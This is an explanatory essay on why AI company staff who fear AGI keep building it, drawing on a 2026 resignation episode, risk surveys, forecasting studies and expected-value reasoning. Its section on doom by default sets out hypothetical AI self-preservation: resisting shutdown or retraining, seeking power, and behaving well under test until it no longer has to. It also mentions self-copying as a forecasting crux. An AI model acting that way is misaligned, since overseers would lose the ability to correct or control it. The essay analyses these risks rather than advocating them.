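# Why people who fear AGI still build it: motivated reasoning or ordinary human priorities

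## What is the puzzle, and whom does it concern?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI able to do roughly all the intellectual work that people can do. Superintelligence is an AI far more capable than any human at nearly everything. A few frontier companies, the ones that train the most capable AI models, are trying to build both. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many people who work at these companies, and some who run them, say in public that the technology could kill everyone. Observers disagree about why they keep building it.

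That disagreement reached a mass audience in September 2026. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quoted a post in which he said that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private.

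Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied 83 minutes later. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity intend. Hubinger wrote that Coxon was correct and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He said he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, then posted his own view. He wrote that AI developers continue despite the risk because of a mixture of commercial incentives and a belief that they are racing against less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. He added that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

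News accounts disagree about when Coxon posted, and disagree more about how long he had worked at Anthropic. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) reproduced the posts with timestamps, which show that Coxon and Hubinger both posted in the first hours of 9 September by universal time, still 8 September in California. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, has Coxon posting on Monday, a day too early. A headline in Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) said he had spent three years at Anthropic, but that was his combined time at OpenAI and Anthropic. TechSpot dates his move to July 2026, and ChinaTechNews' *Who is Jacob Coxon, the ex-Anthropic researcher* (2026) dates it to May. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he had been there four months, which fits May. He therefore knew OpenAI well but was judging Anthropic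 after a short stay.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts at least four earlier warnings of this kind since 2023, including the departures of Geoffrey Hinton from Google and of Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever from OpenAI. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, which means slowing gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. The September exchange showed more directly that people who share a fear of the technology can make different choices. Coxon, Hubinger and Marks described the danger in nearly the same terms, but Coxon left and the other two stayed. In the same week Paul Christiano, who used to run alignment research at OpenAI, joined its board. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, he expects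 humanity to lose control of superintelligence permanently if anyone builds it without more robust alignment.

People in the field call such estimates p(doom), meaning the probability a person assigns to AI causing extinction or a comparable catastrophe. The term is less exact than it sounds, because the event and the date vary by speaker. Hubinger meant the death of all humans within ten years. Marks wrote of extinction "or similarly bad outcomes". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which might include outcomes well short of extinction. Any of these numbers would be alarming in another industry, but surveys of AI researchers suggest that Hubinger's is not unusual in his. Axios compares it to an aircraft maker's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of planes has a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.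 Hardly anyone would board, and most people would expect the company to stop making planes.

### Four groups with different reasons

The people building AI have very different jobs, and a reason for building it that makes sense for one of them may not apply to another.

Executives decide whether a company trains its next model. Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, both signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei justifies continuing by arguing that the transition to powerful AI is "inevitable" and that, if it goes well, it could bring enormous advances in biology, neuroscience and economic development. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, reads the essay as a commitment to racing because others will go ahead regardless. Yet Fortune (2026) reported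 in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause while it prepared to sell shares to the public. An executive can, without contradiction, want every company to stop and refuse to stop alone, so executives' stated fears are a poor guide to what their companies will do next.

Capabilities researchers work on making the models more powerful. Coxon, for example, worked on pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from huge volumes of text, images and code. A former colleague described his job as "building the brain". Researchers in this position control very little. Their decision is mostly about whether to keep a job, and some may never have connected that job with extinction. In *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, The Bhutanese's reprint of his interview with TIME, Coxon says that OpenAI employs many more people than Anthropic who are there just for the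 money or have not really thought about the stakes. He also said that he "definitely" regretted his own part, but that the world had looked very different three years earlier.

Unlike capability researchers, safety staff inside the companies can say that their own work makes the catastrophe less likely. Marks gives this reason for being at Anthropic. Coxon considered moving into safety work before he resigned, but decided against it. In remarks reported by ChinaTechNews, he said that even a safety job at the company seemed to him a way of "being complicit in the race". The two men could agree about the quality of the research and still disagree about whether to do it at such a company. Better safety methods may protect the public, but they may also make it easier for a company to continue developing AGI, and it is hard to tell from the inside which effect is larger.

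Investors supply the money. Amazon, Google and Salesforce put billions into Anthropic in its early years, and Nolan reported in September 2026 that its planned share offering might value it at close to $2 trillion. The shares now trade on Nasdaq. Investors don't need to have a view about extinction. Many people with a financial stake in AI think the talk of it is overblown, so it isn't puzzling when they buy the shares. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that AI developers train their models on, praised Coxon's courage and called talk of "armageddon" irresponsible. People who warn about the risks and people who think the warnings are overblown sometimes argue in public. In August 2026 Amodei published a long defence of how Anthropic talks about AI's risks after the investor Gavin Baker criticised him on a podcast, according to Fortune.

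The groups overlap, since staff often hold shares in their employer. Coxon, for example, gave up his Anthropic shares by leaving early but kept his OpenAI shares. But the puzzle mainly concerns executives and researchers who say they fear AGI.

### The worry came before the products

Some critics think there is no puzzle because the fear is a sales pitch. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, calls the extinction threat a story that the AI industry has imposed. Axios reports the more specific charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would suit the dominant firms. If that were the whole truth, there would be no need to ask why frightened people build AI.

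The companies' early history counts against the idea that these warnings are marketing. Shane Legg helped found DeepMind in London in 2010, and the next year, when the company had nothing to sell, he told an interviewer that AI was his number one risk for the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen. In early 2015 Sam Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A few months later he emailed Elon Musk to say that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google, which by then owned DeepMind, to get there first. That December the two of them and several others launched OpenAI as a nonprofit.

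Anthropic's founders had a similar complaint about OpenAI. According to Fortune (2024), they left because they were concerned that it was putting commerce ahead of safety, and they started Anthropic in 2021. Amodei gave a milder reason for leaving, saying he wanted to build a more trusted model (Fortune, *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI*, 2023). Anthropic has presented itself as the more responsible company ever since, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

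Worry about AI was among the founding motives of all three, alongside scientific ambition and, sooner or later, money. Marketing departments therefore probably did not invent the fear, though sincere fear can still be good publicity. Worry can also lead to more building. OpenAI's founders did not trust Google with the technology, Anthropic's did not trust OpenAI, and each group responded by starting another company to build it. Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they expect no rival to act as responsibly as they would.

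Individual careers can follow the same path. As a schoolboy, Coxon read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book about how a superintelligent AI might escape human control. He later spent three years helping to make AI systems more capable. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because Anthropic was known for its safety efforts, according to Common Dreams, which quotes the Wall Street Journal. He found those efforts earnest but left anyway because he had decided that no company could be trusted to develop the technology responsibly.

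### A first map of the reasons

In 2023, after hundreds of AI scientists and executives had signed the statement on extinction, the researcher Daniel Eth wrote an explanation for lay readers who could not see why the worried ones did not simply quit. He listed seven reasons:

1. Their own research is not the risky kind.
2. AGI is inevitable, and more likely to go well if they are involved.
3. AGI is far enough away that working on AI still makes sense for now.
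4. They are committed to science for its own sake.
5. The benefits of AGI would outweigh even a risk of extinction.
6. Advancing AI lowers the total risk of global catastrophe, because it reduces other dangers.
7. AGI would be worth having even if it did cause human extinction.

Eth said he was neither defending nor criticising these researchers. Some of the reasons concern facts, such as how far off AGI is or whether one person's presence improves the outcome, while the fourth, fifth and seventh depend largely on what a person values. The fifth and seventh are easy to confuse, but the seventh is a much stranger belief. Someone who holds the fifth accepts a chance of extinction for the sake of the good outcome, whereas someone who holds the seventh would accept extinction itself, perhaps because they regard intelligent machines as worthy successors.

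The third reason, that there was plenty of time, has weakened the most. Coxon held roughly this view at OpenAI. He was not very alarmed when members of the safety team left, assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary, and thought of the period as "the warm-up to actual crunchtime". By 2026 Marks was writing that extinction-level outcomes could come in the next few years. Anyone who joined a frontier company in 2023 for this reason now needs a different one to be there.

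The point in Marks's post about less responsible rivals closely resembles Eth's second reason, but Eth's list omits Marks's other point, commercial incentives. It also omits salary, prestige, friends at work and the kind of fatalism that Coxon noticed among his colleagues. Eth collected reasons a researcher could give to defend staying. People rarely defend a decision by saying that it pays well and that everyone they know made the same one, but such things may still be why they made it. A full explanation has to allow for causes that the person would not mention or has not noticed.

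### Three explanations

Motivated reasoning means reaching a conclusion partly because one wants it to be true, usually without noticing. On this account, the builders enjoy the work, the money and the sense of being at the centre of events, so they sincerely find arguments for continuing more convincing than they should. Coxon hinted at this when he told Mills that there was "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help to justify pushing ahead. If Marks is right that senior people worry most, that seems to count against this explanation, since they have the most to gain from believing that all is well. But the bias may affect a different belief. People can see the danger clearly and still believe, because it flatters them, that things will go better if they are involved.

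Under the second explanation, the builders are acting on ordinary priorities and making no error. These priorities are the things most people weigh when they accept risks: their own and their family's lives and health, income, work they enjoy, and their country. Someone with a sick parent may care more about a cure in ten years than about humanity's prospects in ten thousand, and most people would understand why. On this view, the builders want what nearly everyone wants and have an unusual opportunity to pursue it. But people usually accept such risks only for themselves and a few others, while the risk from AGI falls on everyone.

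A third possibility is that the builders and their critics disagree about how likely extinction is. Some critics accept doom by default, the view that superintelligence built with anything like present methods will almost certainly end in human extinction. To them, building it looks like suicide, which no cure or salary could justify. To someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10%, the same project looks more like a gamble, perhaps a terrible one, but of a kind that people sometimes take. Two people who want the same things could therefore disagree about building it only because they estimate the risk differently.

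A little notation shows where the three explanations differ. Let *G* be everything good that a person expects from continuing, for themselves and for others. Let *L* be how bad they take the catastrophe to be, and Δ*p* the amount by which their own work raises its probability. By their own lights, it makes sense to continue if

*G* > Δ*p* × *L*.

The formula uses Δ*p*, which can be far from a person's p(doom). Hubinger puts the total risk above 10%, but if he thinks his research lowers that risk, his Δ*p* is negative, and staying is consistent with everything he wrote. A capability researcher who believes that someone else would do the same work tomorrow will put Δ*p* near zero, but an executive cannot so easily say that. Ordinary priorities affect *G* and *L*, while different beliefs about the danger mostly affect Δ*p*. Motivated reasoning concerns how a person arrived at their figures,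 so it can occur alongside either ordinary priorities or different beliefs.

A researcher may have understandable motives for building AGI and still be doing something indefensible. An argument can also be right even if it is convenient for the person making it. For example, a rival might really build AGI tomorrow. Part of Coxon's complaint, as Stanciuc (2026) summarises it in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, is that private companies should not be making this decision alone. That objection would stand even if everyone inside them had reasoned without bias.

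## How much danger do the builders expect, and why do others expect more or less?

Many AI researchers give an estimate similar to Hubinger's when asked for a number, but very few mention extinction when asked what worries them most about AI. Both results are probably sound, and the difference between them helps explain how people can fear this technology and keep building it.

### Asking for a number

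In 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-term prospects of AI, surveyed people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered, 15% of those contacted. The group asked them to suppose that machines will one day outperform human workers at every task, and to divide 100% probability among long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (such as human extinction). The median probability for the worst category was 5% and the mean was 9%. About 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%, down from 48% in 2022, and one in ten gave it at least 25%.

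Most respondents had mixed expectations. About two-thirds thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of them still gave the worst category of outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Grace and colleagues also asked each respondent more directly about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", using one of three wordings that differed in the cause or the deadline.

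| What respondents gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing that outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high figures. In the middle row, extinction through loss of control of AI received a higher estimate than extinction from AI advances in general. It can't be more probable, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. No individual was inconsistent, since each person saw only one wording. The same thing happened in 2022, which suggests that it wasn't chance. A question that mentions loss of control probably brings a particular story to mind, which makes the outcome feel more likely.

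Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI (the risk of extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower figures after seeing the odds of some rare events. AI researchers may give steadier estimates because they have more practice with numbers, but the difference between 5% and 10% still doesn't deserve much weight.

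The choice of respondents matters too. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the survey was biased towards alarm. People who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about its future. In an extreme case of self-selection, the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a version of the question in the table's first row, three times the figure for AI researchers, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The AI Impacts surveys establish that many publishing researchers will put a serious probability on catastrophe when asked, but they don't establish what the typical researcher believes to within a few percentage points.

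### Asking for a worry

In June and July 2024, a team at University College London invited 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers to take a survey, and analysed 4,260 responses for *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026). Respondents answered one question in their own words, rather than choosing from a list or estimating a probability: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team sorted 3,718 answers by hand into about 50 categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

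Only 3.4% named existential risk. The most common answer was malicious use (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). A broader count of answers about powerful AI would also include alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%), but the total would be at most 10.4% because some answers fall into more than one category.

An open question of this kind records only a respondent's top worry. A researcher who thinks misinformation is certain and extinction has a 10% chance may well write "misinformation", and the 10% will be missing from the results. The AI Impacts question has the opposite fault. Respondents who may not have thought about extinction for months have to estimate its probability, and their estimates don't show how rarely they think about it. Both kinds of answer appear in the AI Impacts data. When Grace and colleagues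 asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years, false information came first, with 86% of respondents calling for substantial or extreme concern. Members of the same group gave a median estimate of 5% or 10% for extinction or severe disempowerment.

The London team goes further. O'Donovan and colleagues think their results show that researchers mostly regard AI as "normal technology", a phrase from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In an article for the research network Responsible AI UK, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they answer, "Our survey suggests not". That goes too far, because a person can be concerned about something that isn't their greatest worry. Also, 51% of the same respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, which fits poorly with seeing AI as a normal technology. Those who agreed were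 likelier to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), and also likelier to want AI developed as fast as possible. The survey is also two and a half years old, and because 77% of respondents worked at universities or research organisations, it is better evidence about the field at large than about frontier companies.

Polls of the American public show a similar pattern. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, noted that they worried much more about people using AI to harm others. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals since 2023 but has hardly changed among conservatives, going from 45% to 44%. When Pew Research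 Center asked a milder question in June 2026, about the growing use of AI in daily life, 52% of US adults were more concerned than excited, up from 37% in 2021, and only 9% were more excited than concerned. Despite these fears, Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and Amodei says he wants roughly the same.

### Does a stated 10% guide anyone?

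Many risk-management frameworks in other fields class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require someone to reduce it, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. By that standard, a figure like Hubinger's would be an emergency, though the comparison is rough because his estimate covers ten years and the AI Impacts questions mostly set no deadline.

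The researchers who gave such figures to AI Impacts did not answer other questions as if there were an emergency. Grace and colleagues asked them what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Only 4.8% chose "much slower". But about 70% wanted society to give more priority to safety research. More than half called alignment a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and more than half thought it was harder than other problems in AI. Yet they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than those other problems.

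*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since these figures add up to 120%, at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a risk can deserve concern and still be smaller than people often claim. But holding both suggests a mild concern that would not make them change jobs.

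Some respondents probably made up a probability when they read the question. Others may sincerely believe their 10% but see no connection with their own work. A university researcher who studies medical images can expect AGI to be dangerous and correctly think that their next paper won't affect the danger. In the notation used earlier, their Δ*p* is close to zero however high their p(doom). Others may think that reducing the danger is a job for safety specialists.

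A risk estimate given in a survey is weak evidence of what someone will do. It is stronger evidence when the person volunteered it and based career decisions on it, as Hubinger and Coxon did, though they made opposite choices.

### Specialists and superforecasters

Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting events, mostly in politics and economics. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and specialists for a tournament on threats to humanity. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?*, which quotes the Economist, reports that the median AI expert put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 at 12% and of extinction at 3%. The median superforecaster put them at 2.1% and 0.38%. The organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments, and discussion went on for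 four months. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group changed the other's views much.

The institute then tried a smaller and more intense exercise, with eleven people worried about AI and eleven sceptics, nine of whom were superforecasters. They read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks in spring 2023. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group's median estimate of the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

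The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether independent testers would discover AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down, but learning the answer was expected to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. Both groups put the chance of AI outperforming people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100 at about 90%, but they disagreed about what would come next. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

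The two groups nearly agreed about the risk over the next thousand years. The worried group put a 40% chance on AI causing extinction, a large fall in population or widespread misery, and the sceptics put it at 30%. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes much of the remaining disagreement to general habits of thought. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted arguments with many steps, while the worried participants started from what happened to large mammals after humans arrived.

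By 2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had been resolved, and the superforecasters and specialists had been about equally accurate on them overall. But the superforecasters had badly underestimated AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, they had given AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. The specialists had given it 8.6%. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters had put an average probability of 9.7% on what happened, and the specialists 24.6%. The superforecasters' low estimates of risk do look weaker if they rested on an expectation of slow progress. However, accuracy about mathematics contests doesn't establish accuracy about extinction, and the people who forecast best were no more or less worried about extinction than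 the rest.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's most recent work, reports forecasts that its panel of AI experts made in May and June 2026. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2100, AI will cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast is 2% if AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Frontier companies are trying to bring about the second scenario, so an executive who tells investors to expect it can't reasonably quote the 2% forecast.

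Members of the public on the same panel gave a 35% chance to a smaller disaster, an AI-driven event by 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave 62%. Widespread concern in polls evidently does not mean that ordinary people assign higher probabilities than experts do.

### Tool or agent?

Field's survey offers one explanation for such gaps. He defined AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists, and asked experts how far they agreed with nine statements. The answers clustered into two outlooks. People who see AI as a controllable tool want AGI sooner, and tend to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, and that catastrophic risks are overstated. Those who see AI as an uncontrollable agent expect drives for self-preservation to emerge on their own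 and want more caution. When asked to rate their agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated on a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers averaged 1.57 and industry respondents averaged 3.57.

Field suspects that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the arguments. Some 63% of his respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AIs with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as staying in operation. (He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Those who knew the term were somewhat less likely to call the risks overstated. But the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and the cause may just as easily run the other way, with worried people reading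 more about safety. When Field had participants read a short passage about AI risk, their views barely changed. His sample also included at most about ten safety researchers, many of them from a fellowship programme he took part in.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used a group of language models to break down interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises, then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect, and much less in their values. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who puts p(doom) below 1%, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who puts it at 99%, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects people to have time to develop countermeasures, including AI assistants that block attacks by other AIs. Yampolskiy thinks permanent control would require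 something like software with no bugs for a century, and that a single failure would be final.

This supports the idea that builders and critics may want the same things but disagree about the danger. It is far from proof, because podcast guests are performing for an audience and often leave their values unstated. Koçak and colleagues found that 42.5% of the premises about what is good or bad were implicit, so the models had to infer them. They also say that the reasons people give in public may not be the ones that led to their opinions.

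### Why some people expect doom by default

The best-known defence of doom by default is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. Their argument belongs to a family that Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out in steps. With the last step, from loss of control to extinction, made explicit, it goes roughly like this:

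1. Developers can't reliably give an AI the goals they intend. King Midas asked for everything he touched to turn to gold, got exactly that, and could no longer eat. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers do not write a modern AI's goals at all. They grow the system through training and find out afterwards what they have.
2. Whatever its final goal, a capable AI will have reasons to stay in operation, keep its goal unchanged, gather resources and become more capable.
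3. An AI that is good at AI research could improve itself, then use the improvements to improve itself further, and so become superintelligent in a fairly short time.
4. When people notice that something is wrong and try to shut the AI down or retrain it, it will resist, because being shut down or changed would frustrate its goal.
5. A superintelligence would win that contest, since it would plan, persuade and find weaknesses better than its opponents.
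6. Humans would then die, because the AI would put the resources they live on to other uses. It needn't hate anyone. As Yudkowsky put it in a line that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes, "you're made of atoms that it can use for something else".

Engineers usually learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and build better the next time. On this view, a misaligned superintelligence would leave nobody alive to learn from the failure.

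Critics dispute almost every step of the argument. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, doubts that a system could be superintelligent without caring about human values. Defenders reply that a system could understand what people value without being moved by it, as con artists do. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey judged power-seeking the least likely of eleven traits to appear in leading AI systems by 2043, and the only one with a median below an even chance. The median respondent thought the argument for rapid self-improvement had about an even chance of being broadly right, but gave only a 10% chance to AI becoming vastly better than humans within two years of matching them. LeCun's defensive AIs would make the final contest less one-sided. The sceptical forecasters thought that killing every human might remain hard even for a very advanced AI.

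Modest disagreements about the steps become large disagreements about the conclusion. Suppose someone gives each of the six steps the same probability, assuming the earlier ones hold. At 99% per step, the probability that all six hold is 94%. At 90% it falls to 53%, at 70% to 12%, and at 50% to under 2%. Someone who finds every step more likely than not can therefore end up close to Hubinger's figure, while someone who is unsure of each step can end up close to the superforecasters'.

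Supporters of doom by default would object that this way of counting assumes extinction requires many things to happen, when survival might require many things to go right. Developers would have to give AI systems the right goals, and keep them right in every later system and at every company. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's study noticed that the worried group put this point first when summarising its own position, but the sceptics left it out when summarising the worried group's position. The six steps also describe only one route. Swoboda and colleagues discuss people using AI to make biological or chemical weapons, which requires no rogue superintelligence.

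The objection is fair, and multiplying the steps does not give anyone's total risk. But it doesn't bring the estimate back up to 95%. An estimate that high requires near certainty that nobody will find a workable method of alignment in time and that no earlier failure will frighten people into stopping. The argument gives good reasons to think both hopes could fail, but it is less persuasive as a reason to be almost sure they will.

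### "Grim cosmic dice"

Amodei (2026) objects to treating the danger as a fixed probability. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he recalls that when he entered the field in 2014, people sometimes imagined building AI as rolling "a set of grim cosmic dice." He thought then, and still thinks, that the chance of disaster depends on what developers and governments do. The risk that someone uses a model to make a biological weapon depends on its safeguards, and the risk of losing control of it depends on how carefully its developers train it, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He writes that the right choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

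He is right that a single p(doom) hides the part that people control. But a risk that depends on conduct is still a risk, and to estimate it one has to guess how people will behave. Let *c* be the probability that developers everywhere take enough care, *r*₁ the risk if they do and *r*₂ the risk if they don't. The total is then

*p* = *c* × *r*₁ + (1 − *c*) × *r*₂.

With made-up values of 60% for *c*, 2% for *r*₁ and 40% for *r*₂, the total is about 17%. Raising *c* to 90% brings it down to about 6%. That reduction is a good reason to work on safeguards and regulation, but Amodei controls only one company and has only some influence over *c*. His own estimate of a 25% chance that things go really badly presumably already allows for carelessness elsewhere. He may not think of the outcome as a roll of the dice, but the people who would bear the consequences have no more say in it than if it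 were.

Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that *r*₁ itself is close to 100% for superintelligence, because present methods offer no way to be careful enough. Testing models patiently and publishing everything learned may make weaker systems safer, but a system that can recognise a test may behave well until it no longer has to. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence supports this view somewhat, though it doesn't show that no such plan is possible. Amodei's position depends on someone finding a plan before it is needed, which is much of his case for slowing down.

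### If institutions set the pace

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a third view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay. They call AI transformative, expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, though they don't assume that this will lead to superintelligence. Their main claim is that how fast AI affects the world will depend more on human and organisational change than on the models' capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They want institutional reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

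If they are right, rapid self-improvement in a laboratory would not lead directly to power over the world, and people would have time to notice failures and respond. Someone who accepts this can build better models with a fairly clear conscience, as long as other people are strengthening the institutions. The sceptical superforecasters reasoned in much the same way, starting from the view that change is slow.

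People who expect more danger reply that institutions slow down the use of AI by hospitals, courts and banks, but a frontier company needs nobody's permission to use its own model for its own research. The dangerous part of the process could therefore happen where there are the fewest restraints. A misaligned superintelligence also wouldn't have to wait for society to adopt it. Their argument depends on a great deal of power coming from thinking and computing, without slow experiments, factories or human cooperation. Nobody has good evidence about how much power can be gained this way. This may be the most important disagreement between people who expect a difficult century and people who expect humanity not to survive it, and the forecasters did not settle it in eight weeks of argument.

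### The puzzle at 2%, 20% and 95%

None of these surveys was designed to sample the staff of frontier companies, so it remains uncertain how much danger the builders as a group expect. This matters because what needs explaining about their conduct depends on how much danger they expect.

Suppose that a single decision settled whether anyone ever built AGI, and that without it life would go on much as it does now. Let *p* be the probability of extinction, *L* the value of everything extinction would destroy, and *B* the additional good if AGI turns out well. On a simple expected-value calculation, building is worthwhile only if

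*B* / *L* > *p* / (1 − *p*).

If AGI has a 2% chance of killing everyone, the benefits need to be worth about a fiftieth of everything humanity stands to lose to justify the risk. A researcher who believes that figure and hopes for cures to major diseases can think the project is a good one without self-deception or unusual values. That doesn't by itself excuse the choice, since a 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 160 million deaths, and nobody asked those people whether they accept the risk.

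If the chance of extinction were 95%, the benefits of AGI would have to be nineteen times as valuable as everything lost to justify the risk, and almost no ordinary good could be. Anyone who believed that figure and kept making AI more powerful would have to think that their own work made no difference, or that extinction was not so bad. But the builders who give public estimates put the chance much lower.

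At 20%, the benefits would have to be worth a quarter of everything there is to lose. Someone might believe they are, or that a worse developer would otherwise build AGI first, or that their own involvement lowers the risk. These are large claims, and a person who accepts a one-in-five chance of extinction needs at least one of them to be true. Hubinger and Amodei each define the event loosely, but their estimates are much closer to this case than to either of the other two.

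## Can cures, wealth and longer lives justify a risk of extinction?

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives a medical reason for building AI. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he survived an early-stage cancer that nobody could have treated fifty years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years and make the world much richer.

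Everyone alive today is going to die even if humanity survives, most of them within several decades. Someone who takes an existing-people view, counting only benefits and harms to people alive now, may therefore see a risky AGI as those people's best chance of living much longer, even if a one-in-five chance of extinction sounds far too high. This is the strongest case for building AGI that rests on ordinary priorities, whether or not it also serves as an excuse.

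### A bet on one's own lifespan

Take someone who cares only about how long they will live. They have *L* years left without AGI and *M* years if AGI succeeds. If it fails, which has probability *p*, they die at once. Building AGI now gives them more expected years than never building it if (1 − *p*) × *M* is greater than *L*, which means

*p* < 1 − *L* / *M*.

This is the earlier comparison of *B*/*L* with *p*/(1 − *p*), except that *L* now stands for one person's remaining years and *B* for the years that AGI would add. For someone with 40 years left, it gives these limits:

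| What AGI would do if it succeeded | Years left (*M*) | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Add five years | 45 | 11% |
| Add twenty years | 60 | 33% |
| Double the time left | 80 | 50% |
| Come close to ending ageing | 1,000 | 96% |

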